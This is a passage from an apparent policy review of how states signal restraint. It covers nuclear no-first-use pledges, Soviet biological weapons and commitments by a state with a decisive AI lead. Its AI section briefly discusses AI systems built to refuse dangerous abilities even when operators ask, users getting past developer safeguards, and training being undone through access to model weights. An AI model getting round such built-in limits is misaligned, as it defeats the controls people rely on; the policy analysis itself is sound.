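This kind of selection probably does not fully explain Fuhrmann and Sechser's result, because it should affect treaties too. Endangered states have the most reason to seek a nuclear-armed ally, yet the benefit of such alliances is clear in the data. Danger could hide the effect of weapons but not of treaties only if protectors used different criteria for each. They might, for example, have signed treaties with states they would clearly defend and sent weapons to those that doubted them, since one purpose of nuclear sharing was to reassure allies that had doubts.

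Crisis data can also miss the most convincing deployments, because a rival that believes a state will fight may never challenge it. The crises that do occur involve rivals that saw the state's alliances and bases and challenged it anyway. Studies of crises therefore tend to understate how well standing forces deter. They may overstate the effect of mobilising, if governments mobilise mainly when they expect the other side to give way.

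Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued in her 2016 book *Cheap Threats* that American threats lost credibility once drones, contractors and a volunteer army let the United States use force with little sacrifice. She found that 55 per cent of these threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards. Sechser points out in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* that these percentages are based on 19 cases, and that chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in five.

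He then questions three of the Cold War successes. In 1970, for instance, the United States sent naval forces to the Mediterranean while Syrian tanks were invading Jordan, and the tanks withdrew. Sechser argues that the ships were there to keep the Soviet Union out, and that mechanical breakdowns and fierce Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrians. Reclassifying the three cases lowers the Cold War success rate to 27 per cent, and the difference between the two periods nearly disappears. He claims only that these cases are ambiguous, not that they were clear failures.

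Sechser also doubts that threats become uninformative when a country can use force with little sacrifice. He thinks recent American signals have been all too clear. When the United States protects its soldiers and avoids long ground wars, adversaries infer that it will not make large sacrifices. In 2011 President Obama said he would not send ground troops to Libya. His statement was believable because a leader who wanted to frighten Muammar Gaddafi would have had no motive to make it up, not because making it required any sacrifice.

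### The missing evidence on peaceful aims

All of these studies are about resolve. Katagiri and Min measured whether American officials thought the Soviet Union would use force, Post and Sechser measured whether targets complied, and Fuhrmann and Sechser measured whether anyone attacked. None of these outcomes shows whether a government came to believe that its rival had limited aims.

An ally may escape attack because its neighbour was deterred or because the neighbour never wanted to attack, and both cases appear in the data as peace. If a target gives way to a threat and then rearms out of fear, the threat is still coded as a success.

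The Berlin study illustrates the gap, since all 91 of its actions were hostile. In October 1961 Soviet and American tanks faced each other about 100 yards apart at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point between the two halves of the city, until both sides backed down. Such a withdrawal might reassure a rival, but the study has no category for it.

To apply Katagiri and Min's method to this question, researchers would have to code withdrawals and force cuts alongside the hostile acts, and train the algorithm to find passages in which American officials judged Soviet aims to be limited. They would still have few cases, because governments halt convoys far more often than they give up the forces needed for an attack.

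## Pledges checked against deployments: nuclear no-first-use and biological weapons

Governments seldom give up the forces they would need for an attack, but several have promised not to use a particular weapon first. A nuclear no-first-use pledge is a promise to use nuclear weapons only after someone else has. China has made this pledge since its first nuclear test in 1964, and the Soviet Union made it in 1982. The two governments used similar words but kept very different forces, so comparing them helps show what posture adds to a promise. The United States went further with biological weapons, renouncing them in 1969 and then destroying its stocks, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme.

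### The Soviet pledge of 1982

In June 1982 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to a special United Nations session on disarmament, promising that the Soviet Union would not use nuclear weapons first. NZPA-Reuter's *Kremlin N-arms pledge* reported that the promise took effect immediately. Brezhnev contrasted it with NATO's doctrine, which allowed first use, and invited the other nuclear powers to follow his example. The Kremlin had said the same thing before, but never in an international forum, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *They won't initiate N-use, Soviets vow at UN parley* (1982).

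The Soviet pledge could take effect at once because it required no change in the number, location or readiness of nuclear weapons. A later government could drop it just as quickly, as Russia did in 1993. A state that planned to strike first would also have had good reason to make the pledge. Moscow was trying to enlist Western peace groups against the missiles that NATO planned to station in Western Europe, and the pledge made NATO look more likely to start a nuclear war.

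No nuclear-armed member of NATO made the same promise. NATO relied on the threat of first use to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces, so its members had reason to refuse even if they thought Brezhnev was sincere.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Alexander Haig, the American Secretary of State, saying in a meeting with Gromyko that Soviet slogans meant little beside actions that threatened peace. He was talking about the previous decade, not this pledge in particular, but a government that took this view would hardly have given much weight to a promise made at the United Nations.

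Four years after the Soviet no-first-use pledge, CIA analysts wrote in *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986) that Soviet doctrine treated the first massed nuclear strike as decisive and possibly war-winning. They called the doctrine "preeminently concerned with first use" and saw in it a strong bias towards preemption, which means striking first because the other side seems about to strike. A preemptive strike would have broken the pledge, but Soviet leaders could have ordered it out of fear.

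### What Warsaw Pact files add

Historians have since found some of the Warsaw Pact's plans, mainly in the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies. In February 2000, Petr Luňák discovered the first war plan to emerge from these archives, and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, published it. The plan dates from 1964, so it cannot show whether the 1982 pledge changed anything.

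Hans Rühle, a senior German defence official, and his son Michael, who worked at NATO, described secret planning for a massive surprise nuclear attack on Germany and Western Europe, according to the Washington Examiner's *Combing the Cold War Archives*. They drew on documents that the Czech government had declassified. The plan would contradict the no-first-use pledge if the plan was still in force after June 1982. Even then, the contradiction would be only partial, because general staffs also prepare plans that their governments hope never to use.

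The archives also show that seeing a rival's real plans may not be reassuring. According to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* (2003), East German spies obtained NATO's war plans, which were essentially defensive, but East German and Soviet leaders regarded them as cover for a coming first strike. NATO had not meant them to see the plans, so the documents should have been more convincing than any public statement. The leaders may have been suspicious partly because NATO would have needed much the same aircraft and missiles to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons as to launch a surprise attack.

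These fears peaked in 1983. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike under cover of that autumn's NATO exercises. During one exercise in November, Soviet units in East Germany put aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert, according to American intelligence records. This was 17 months after the pledge, and a NATO officer who saw the bombs could easily have concluded that the pledge was worthless, but a state that feared attack would also have ordered the alert.

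### China's small force

China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". For decades its forces were consistent with this promise. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals, once estimated that China had about 200 warheads, and the Pentagon's estimate was still in the low 200s in 2020, far too few to destroy the American arsenal in a first strike.

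China also kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which mainly handicaps a state that plans to strike first. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, point out that China has launchers in tunnels spread across vast mountain ranges, so even a large nuclear power could not destroy all of China's missiles.

An aggressor that could not afford more warheads would also have a small arsenal, but the country's stock of bomb material suggests that poverty does not fully explain why China's arsenal was small. China reportedly stopped making plutonium for weapons in the mid-1980s, yet its existing stocks have been enough to double the arsenal over the past five years and could support about 1,000 warheads. China had therefore left much of this material unused for about three decades.

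American agencies kept expecting China's restraint to end. Their analysts could not see it clearly because China has never published the size of its arsenal. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the Pentagon's later figure for that year.

India made a similar pledge after its 1998 nuclear tests, but it is narrower than China's because India's 2003 doctrine keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major chemical or biological attack. India traditionally kept warheads apart from missiles, but missile submarines weaken that practice, since they deter little if their warheads stay ashore. In 2019 the Indian defence minister said the policy's future would depend on circumstances.

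### Silos, warheads and faster launch

In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite images reported that China was building missile silos in its northern deserts. Construction began in 2020 on three fields, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. Another 30 silos elsewhere bring the total to about 350. The three fields are out of range of American conventional cruise missiles.

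China's arsenal has also grown quickly. The Pentagon's estimate passed 400 warheads in 2022, 500 in 2023 and 600 in 2024. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon said that production had slowed but still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Independent estimates are similar. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimated about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*, and about 620 in 2026.

It is much less certain that China has changed how it stores warheads. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos with missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and found no widespread loading, though they accept they could have missed it. They can match the Pentagon's warhead total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the silos. They still believe China stores nearly all its warheads away from launchers. Kristensen (2026) suggests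 that about 34 warheads, or roughly one in 18, may have been on missiles in January 2026, but stresses the uncertainty.

In early 2024, American intelligence agencies reported that some of China's missile silos had lids that would not open properly, and blamed corruption. That spring, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to hide repairs. An analyst who counted finished silos before then may have overestimated how many missiles China could launch.

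The Pentagon also believes that China is moving towards launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. It cites the silos, China's early-warning satellites (probably five by early 2025) and rapid-launch exercises. In a November 2021 drill, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. It is unclear from the report of the drill whether the battalion had a nuclear role.

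Launch on warning is compatible with a no-first-use pledge if the warning is correct, because the enemy has already fired. If the warning is false, the state will have used nuclear weapons first by mistake. The table shows how each change could serve both a state that means to keep the pledge and one that might break it.

| Change | Use to a state that will keep the pledge | Use to a state that might strike first | What outsiders can confirm |
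|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads | More survive an attack | It can hit more targets | Only rough estimates |
| New silos | An attacker has to spend warheads on each one, even if it is empty | Missiles can launch quickly | The silos, but often not whether they hold missiles |
| Warheads on missiles in peacetime | It can retaliate sooner | It avoids moving warheads before an attack, which might alert the enemy | Very little |
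| Early-warning satellites and launch drills | Missiles can leave before an attack destroys them | The satellites might later support a defence against retaliation | The satellites, and a few of the drills |

Growth in China's arsenal is by itself weak evidence against its no-first-use pledge, because a state that will never strike first has to retaliate with whatever survives an attack. With 200 warheads, China could use all of them if it struck first, but if an attack destroyed nine-tenths of them, it would have only 20 left, some of which missile defences might stop. With 620 warheads, it would have 62 left after the same attack.

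Keeping warheads on missiles would be stronger evidence than building silos that China would break its no-first-use pledge. Suppose an American analyst is 80 per cent sure that China will keep the pledge. She thinks 5 in 10 states that keep such a pledge would build the silos, compared with 8 in 10 that break it. Seeing the silos should lower her confidence to about 71 per cent. If she thinks only 2 in 10 pledge-keeping states would keep their warheads permanently on missiles, compared with 8 in 10 pledge-breaking states, confirming that China does so should lower her confidence from 80 to 50 per cent. However, although she can see the silos, she probably cannot see whether the warheads are on the missiles.

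### Whether China's pledge still binds

China's government says nothing has changed. In a white paper in late 2025, it repeated the pledge and said it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level national security requires. The Wire China quotes the government's claim that it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". In April 2026, it told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that its forces stay at a moderate level of alert and would go on higher alert only under nuclear threat.

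These statements are hard to test because China has never defined the minimum or explained what would count as an arms race. Officials have called the Pentagon's claims exaggerated, but the government has barely acknowledged the silo fields. A government that built them only to survive an attack could say so with little risk, since the silos are already visible from space.

Tong Zhao, an expert on China's nuclear policy, explains the build-up differently. According to Semafor's summary of his view, Beijing thought its apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness and wanted to undermine Washington's confidence in American dominance. The build-up would then be partly a signal of resolve, which does not require a plan to strike first. Zhao also says that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy, so American analysts may be looking for a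 settled intention that few people in Beijing could describe.

American officials have said that China is abandoning its policy of minimum deterrence and seeking to match the United States. Warhead counts do not yet support the claim that it is seeking to match the United States. Breaking Defense (2025) put the American total at 5,177, including weapons awaiting dismantlement. Even if China had 1,500 warheads by 2035, as the Pentagon once projected, that would be only about 29 per cent of the American total. The Pentagon has left that projection out of its reports since 2023.

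The doubts about the pledge itself are harder to dismiss. Chinese officials have privately said in the past that China could use nuclear weapons if its nuclear forces came under conventional attack. The Pentagon believes Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if a defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule. But Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that China has departed from the pledge, and suggest that a larger arsenal might make its leaders less likely to overreact in a crisis.

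On this evidence, the pledge may be as sincere as ever, but China's posture supports it less than it did in 2019. A stockpile much above 1,000 would need new plutonium, and China has been building reactors and reprocessing plants that could supply it. These plants take years to build, so foreign analysts would have some warning. But analysts have less official information now, because China stopped reporting its separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency after 2017.

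### The American renunciation of 1969

President Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. The United States then destroyed its agents and munitions, with American and foreign journalists watching, and converted its facilities to other uses. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the Soviet Union and other states. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the two powers had removed from Britain's draft both a ban on research and provisions for on-site inspection.

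Leitenberg dates the Soviet leadership's approval of a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme to the end of 1971, when the destruction of American stocks was already under way. The expanded programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that could start producing agents on a large scale if war seemed near. Together these plants could have begun making thousands of tons within a year of an order.

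Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, treats distrust of the American renunciation as an important influence on the Soviet decision to expand its biological weapons program. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to former American weapons facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial. The visit also came months after Moscow had approved the expansion, too late to prevent it.

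Scientists from the secret Soviet laboratories told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had told them American offensive work was continuing. Some thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas believes that senior intelligence officials must have known the truth but did not necessarily pass it on. According to the version that spread, the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies.

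Journalists who watched the destruction of the known stocks could not tell whether others existed. Suppose a Soviet analyst thought it equally likely that Washington had stopped its work and that it had moved the work elsewhere. Suppose also that a government that had stopped would always destroy its stocks in public, and that one hiding a new programme would do so nine times in ten. Watching the destruction should then raise the analyst's confidence that Washington had stopped from 50 to only about 53 per cent. A state can also produce new stocks quickly, as the Soviet plants show, so destroying old ones does little to prevent it from rearming.

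Even with better inspections, the renunciation would have been weak evidence of intent. The Americans had concluded that biological weapons were not militarily useful, and they kept their nuclear arsenal. An aggressive government that agreed with this assessment might have made the same decision.

American agencies also gave Moscow false reasons for doubt. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons since 1965. After November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive programme continued, and stopped only in mid-1971, after the National Security Council and the CIA found out. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, passed on some of the false reports (Garthoff, 2000, "Polyakov's Run").

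Historians disagree about whether the deception mattered. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme, as quoted in the Bangor Daily News (2012), says the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book from the Federation of American Scientists, says more cautiously that it may have reinforced an existing belief that the American programme had never ended. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not influenced the decision to violate the convention. He noted that the Central Committee papers he had obtained never mention it, although they date only from 1986 to 1992. Both of his conclusions could be right, since Moscow may have broken the treaty for its own reasons and made more anthrax because of the false reports.

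Soviet officials had motives unrelated to American behaviour. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, wanted money to modernise Soviet biology and reportedly said the leadership would refuse to fund ten drugs but fully support one weapon. Some defence officials considered biological weapons ineffective and unnecessary, and Nixon's decision to renounce them may have strengthened their case. Zilinskas thinks Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, probably answered these officials by claiming that Washington had lied. If so, doubts about the renunciation helped settle the argument in Moscow, and more visible disarmament might have influenced it.

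But the Soviet government might have continued its programme even if it had been certain that the Americans had disarmed. A government looking for an advantage could have seen a rival without biological weapons as a reason to build more of its own.

The Soviet Union's own promise was even harder to check. American intelligence knew little about the Soviet biological weapons programme until a senior scientist defected in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, British and American leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed even as he cut Soviet conventional forces, and Russia publicly admitted to it only in 1992. Cuts in one kind of force therefore revealed little about another that the same government was hiding.

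### How much these cases can prove

These comparisons cover only four governments, which differed in much more than posture. China had a small arsenal and faced two much larger ones. The Soviet Union had an enormous arsenal and faced an alliance that openly reserved the right to strike first. The United States gave up biological weapons, which it considered of little use, and the same laboratory can be used for medicine or for weapons. These differences could explain much of the variation in how rivals responded.

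The evidence of what rivals believed is also uneven. CIA analysts wrote their 1986 assessment in secret, so they had little reason to adjust it for the public, but it represents the view of one agency in one NATO country. The Pentagon publishes its reports on China for Congress, and Kristensen and colleagues warn that such assessments can reflect worst-case thinking. Documents from the time of the Soviet biological decision remain classified, and the scientists who have spoken about it had no access to the highest-level discussions.

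China since 2020 offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because it has kept the wording of its no-first-use pledge while changing its forces. American doubts about the pledge have grown over that period. But relations between the two countries have also worsened, and that alone could have made American officials more suspicious of a promise they had never fully trusted.

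## Models of restraint for a state that may gain a decisive lead in AI

China's nuclear pledge concerns weapons that its main rivals also have. A promise not to attack is harder to believe from a state that may soon have power nobody else can match. Some researchers think advanced AI could put the United States in that position. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how Washington could convince its rivals that it would not use such a lead to end their existence as independent states.

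Patell and Guest have in mind AI systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual work. The United States might build these well before anyone else, because it already has several advantages and better AI may speed up further AI development. A rival that expects to be at America's mercy in three years may prefer to attack now, even at some risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to answer any bid for dominance in AI with preventive sabotage, and think this threat could deter such bids. Patell and Guest would rather reduce the rival's reason to attack. They use "restraint" to mean choosing not to threaten a rival's survival even when one easily could. A state can do this and still keep its lead.

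### Doubts about a decisive lead

Patell and Guest define a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way in every field of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Better drones or a richer economy alone would not be enough. Against a nuclear power, the state would also have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could accept.

Fearon doubts that any AI could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he points out that an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at about the same time. The attack would have thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. A cyberattack would probably disable the rival's command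 network only temporarily. Even against a perfect missile defence, the rival could still smuggle small nuclear devices across the border.

A large lead in wealth would not change this. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States has not been able to stop it from developing nuclear weapons.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from IAPS, the institute where Guest works, gives similar reasons. It adds that China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI improved over months or years, though a sudden breakthrough might take it by surprise. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, stresses that a state would still have to turn its AI into wealth, weapons and influence, and might sometimes fail.

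These are good reasons to think a decisive lead unlikely, at least against a state with well-protected nuclear forces. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize less vital territory, and he worries about a Chinese attack on American forces near Taiwan. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead to war even if such a strike were technically impossible. Washington might therefore need to reassure rivals that it won't attempt a disarming strike, even if it could never carry one out.

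### Why an aggressor would pay any price

Patell and Guest see two problems with signals that a state sends before it has the lead. First, the gains from exploiting the lead may be much larger than ordinary costs. If AI brought very fast economic growth, a sum that seems huge today might later be trivial to the country that paid it. Second, the state's aims may change once it has the lead, since leaders who meant their promises may want more when more is within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so nobody's record is much of a guide.

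In one model, a state is about to gain the lead and a rival has to decide beforehand whether to attack. The state is either restrained, meaning it would gain nothing by overrunning the rival, or aggressive. Suppose, for illustration, that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 20 to both types, and that exploiting the lead is worth another 100 to the aggressive type. The rival will attack unless it sees a particular gesture from the state.

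| What the state does | Restrained state ends with | Aggressor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the rival attacks | 0 | 0 |
| Pays 15 that it cannot recover | 5 | 105 |
| Pays 25 that it cannot recover | −5 | 95 |
| Leaves a refundable deposit of 60 | 20 | 60 if it exploits the lead, 20 if it keeps its word |
| Leaves a refundable deposit of 110 | 20 | 10 if it exploits the lead, 20 if it keeps its word |

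A restrained state will accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid the attack, and an aggressor will accept up to 120. The aggressor would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained state would, so a sunk cost cannot distinguish them. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the state bears them whether or not it exploits the lead.

In the earlier model, scrapping tanks could distinguish peaceful states from aggressive ones because an aggressor that kept its tanks could still use them. In this model, the rival attacks any state that refuses to make the gesture, so an aggressor gains nothing by refusing. It will accept almost any condition that keeps it safe until it has the lead.

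That conclusion depends on the threat of attack being strong. Suppose attacking were so difficult that the rival would strike only 1 in 10 states that refused. An aggressor could then expect 108 by refusing, so it would reject any condition that took away the use of its lead and left it with 20. A restrained state could expect only 18 by refusing, so it would accept if it lost less than 2 by doing so. In this example, a concession is better evidence of a state's aims when the state has little to fear from refusing.

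A refundable deposit works differently because the state gets it back if it keeps its word and loses it otherwise, which makes it one of Quek's reducible costs. With a deposit of 60, an aggressor still does better by exploiting the lead and losing the money. Once the deposit exceeds 100, it does better by keeping its word. Both types then make the deposit and keep their word, so the rival learns nothing about the state's aims but no longer needs to know them.

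Patell and Guest find one case in which a deposit reveals whether a state is an aggressor. If an aggressor fears that leaving its lead unused will let the rival catch up and inflict a loss of 30, it would rather fight now than leave a deposit of more than 120. Its refusal reveals that it is an aggressor, but the result is the war that the deposit was supposed to prevent.

A public pledge would serve the same purpose as a deposit if the state would lose more than 100 by breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that it would lose that much. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country had gained from it, and other governments would have few ways to punish a state that no longer depended on them.

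### What a rival's uncertainty changes

So far the rival has known that the lead was coming. Patell and Guest think a real rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one against the rival's survival. Suppose the rival sees a 30 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States is about to get it if it is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival's survival. The danger the rival faces is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6 per cent. If American gestures of restraint cut the 40 per cent to 20, the danger would fall to 3 per cent.

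In their model, the rival holds off only if this danger is no greater than the cost of war divided by the loss from being overrun. If war would cost the rival 20 and being overrun would cost it 400, the limit is 5 per cent, and the gestures narrowly prevent a war. If being overrun would cost only 200, the limit is 10 per cent, and the rival would have held off without them. Modest gestures therefore prevent war only in a fairly narrow range of cases. If the rival were certain that the lead was possible and coming, the danger would start at 40 per cent, and halving it would still leave it above both limits.

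The same limit applies to changes in aims. Suppose the rival is sure that today's American government is restrained, but thinks that 1 in 20 such governments turns aggressive each year. If the lead is two years away, the chance that the government turns aggressive before then is almost 10 per cent, twice what the rival will accept. Patell and Guest apply this argument to pledges as well, which seems too pessimistic, because a penalty large enough to deter an aggressive government would also deter one that became aggressive later, unless the prize had grown in the meantime.

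Rivals may also expect to catch up, in which case the reassurance has to last only until they do.

Uncertainty could also make matters worse. Kreps and colleagues disagree about this. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, murky period before advanced AI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. A frightened rival might put the first two chances at 80 and 90 per cent, which makes the danger about 29 per cent. Halving the last chance would still leave the danger at about 14 per cent.

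### Chips held abroad as a deposit

A deposit that the state gets back on a fixed date is of little use, because an aggressor can wait for the refund and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest depositing compute, which the state can keep using. The United States would house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. To take the chips back by force, an aggressor would have to attack the host at the same time as its intended victim, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it learned of an attack.

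The deposit is hard to make large enough, because it has to be worth more than the gains from dominance and a country made rich by AI might hardly miss it. Patell and Guest suggest adding to it as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. If the deposit consists of chips, the state would also have to keep replacing them, because newer ones soon overtake them.

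A rival's inspectors could count the American chips in a foreign building if the host let them in. They would find it much harder to learn how many chips the United States had at home, and so how much losing the ones abroad would hurt it. The rival would also need to trust the host to notice a covert attack, blame the right country and then destroy chips belonging to the strongest state in the world. An American ally would be a poor host, and a friend of the rival might seize the chips on a pretext.

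Patell and Guest also consider a version without a host, in which some of the state's own assets, such as the power supply to its military data centres, would shut down automatically on evidence that it had struck first. They compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The rival would have to check that the shutdown mechanism was real, and the United States would have to be sure that nobody could trigger it with forged evidence.

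### Weapons built only to respond

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced technology might allow "active shields", weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Jervis's defensive weapons were defensive because they could not move. Built-in sensors and software would instead limit active shields to defense, by checking whether the state was under attack before unlocking the weapon.

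A rival would have to confirm that the weapon's lock exists, that the owner cannot remove it, and that the owner is not building unlocked copies elsewhere. The lock must also detect attacks reliably, because the owner might fake an attack to release the weapon, or an enemy might disguise a real one to keep it locked. In negotiations over the conditions for firing, each side would have reason to propose the ones it secretly knew how to fake.

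A simpler rule would be easier to check. For example, a missile that disables itself inside the rival's airspace needs only to detect its own location. The codes that prevent anyone from firing American nuclear weapons without authorisation are a partial precedent for such locks, but they restrain individual officers and leave the government free to fire.

Patell and Guest add that such weapons would offer little reassurance if the state also kept a large arsenal without locks. Jervis's point about city defences strengthens this objection, because even a perfectly verified missile shield might frighten a nuclear rival.

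### Model specifications and war-powers law

Some measures need no new technology. The United States could have AI developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI should behave. This would be in line with pledges the country has already made, such as the one in the United Nations Charter.

Publishing a document that describes how an AI should behave reveals little on its own about a state's intent, because an aggressor would gladly publish the same text. The commitment would be slightly harder to break if the rules for government use required audits and a public procedure for any change. A rival can read the document but cannot see whether the military's copy of the AI follows it. Training sometimes fails to produce the behaviour described, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that encode what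 it has learned, can cheaply undo that training.

Patell and Guest would also give Congress more say over the use of force. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who acts without authorisation has to report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. Administrations have argued that some operations fall outside these limits, as with the 2011 air strikes on Libya, so the wording of any new law would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. It might not have applied to a strike by AI-designed weapons that involved no soldiers and was over in a day. Congress passed neither that bill nor two later reform attempts.

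A statute is the easiest of these measures to check, because a foreign government can read it. It is harder to tell whether a president is secretly breaking it. American law defines covert action as activity in which the government does not intend its role to be apparent, and in extraordinary circumstances it allows the president to tell only eight members of Congress. A statute also deters a president only if Congress would object to a successful strike on an adversary. And new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons were close.

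### Giving up the option

The strongest measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would remove the state's ability to exploit its lead. The state would build AI systems that lacked the most threatening abilities, or that refused to use them even when their operators asked. In the example, this takes away the aggressor's extra 100, so no deposit is needed.

Nobody yet knows how to reliably build a lasting guarantee into an AI system's behaviour. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Research that leads to new medicines may also lead to new weapons, so a guarantee broad enough to reassure a rival might forbid much useful science. AI systems also help to build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the guarantee on to the next. A technique that fixed an AI's behaviour permanently might make mistakes impossible to correct,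 or might fix the wrong behaviour. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips able to enforce such limits might take several years to develop.

The rival would have to confirm that every AI system it knew about was safe and that there were no others. To rule out hidden ones, it might need to track much of America's compute and search for secret data centres. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two of the contributors to Kreps and colleagues, call AI a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would have to see military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on watermarks, separate hardware or other standards that make military AI recognisable. This would restore something like the difference between a tank and a fixed gun, though a government could still turn a civilian system to military use.

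### Companies that rivals treat as the state

In the United States, private companies build the most capable AI. Patell and Guest argue that their measures should still be aimed at the government, partly because it buys from these companies. They also cite Xiao's 2025 finding that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the superhuman Go-playing program AlphaGo, to American state power. The US government's defence contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to 200 million dollars each, are likely to reinforce that view.

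If a rival thinks companies speak for their government, it may take a developer's boast as a government threat, or a developer's commercial caution as national policy. The rival would learn little from either about the president's aims, because the company bears the cost and the president commands the armed forces.

In *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. Their case studies covered military AI, the promotion of "democratic AI" and the release of large language models by private firms. They classed public commitments to test AI models as tied hands, licensing requirements and testing facilities as sunk costs, long-term accounting for the chips in data centres as an installment cost, and investment in AI that is easier to interpret as a reducible cost.

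Many of these would reveal little about whether a state plans to attack, because a government bent on conquest would also want well-tested AI that its generals could understand. Accounting for chips is more informative, since it would hamper a state that wanted to train a dangerous system in secret. But CSET was addressing a broader problem than Patell and Guest were. It asked how governments and companies can avoid misunderstanding each other while they compete, and a signal can help with that without separating aggressors from everyone else.

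The brief also warns that signals can have unintended costs. American talk of democratic AI may alienate partners who do not share democratic values and invite charges of hypocrisy. The openness that makes a signal visible can also conflict with privacy and security, and this conflict would be far sharper for the guarantees Patell and Guest describe.

### Making a rival's aims matter less

RAND researchers have put less weight on proving intentions. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but concedes that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He relies mainly on resilience, meaning defences, dispersed facilities and a society able to keep working under attack. He also thinks the danger of a sudden takeover is overstated, because AI will advance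 in many small steps and unevenly across fields.

He finds the threat of sabotage proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues hard to believe because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. If he is right, an aggressor has less reason to copy a peaceful state's concessions, which makes those concessions better evidence of peaceful intent.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to be able to withstand a rival's advances, whichever country reaches AGI first. Root (2026) uses game models of the race in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, and finds that shared dangers, such as AI misuse or loss of control over AI, could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate.

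CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* uses "restraint" in a different sense, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments that the United States would adopt for its own benefit. Such a policy might reassure China as a side effect, and because Washington would not have designed it to impress anyone, Beijing might treat it as an index of US intent.

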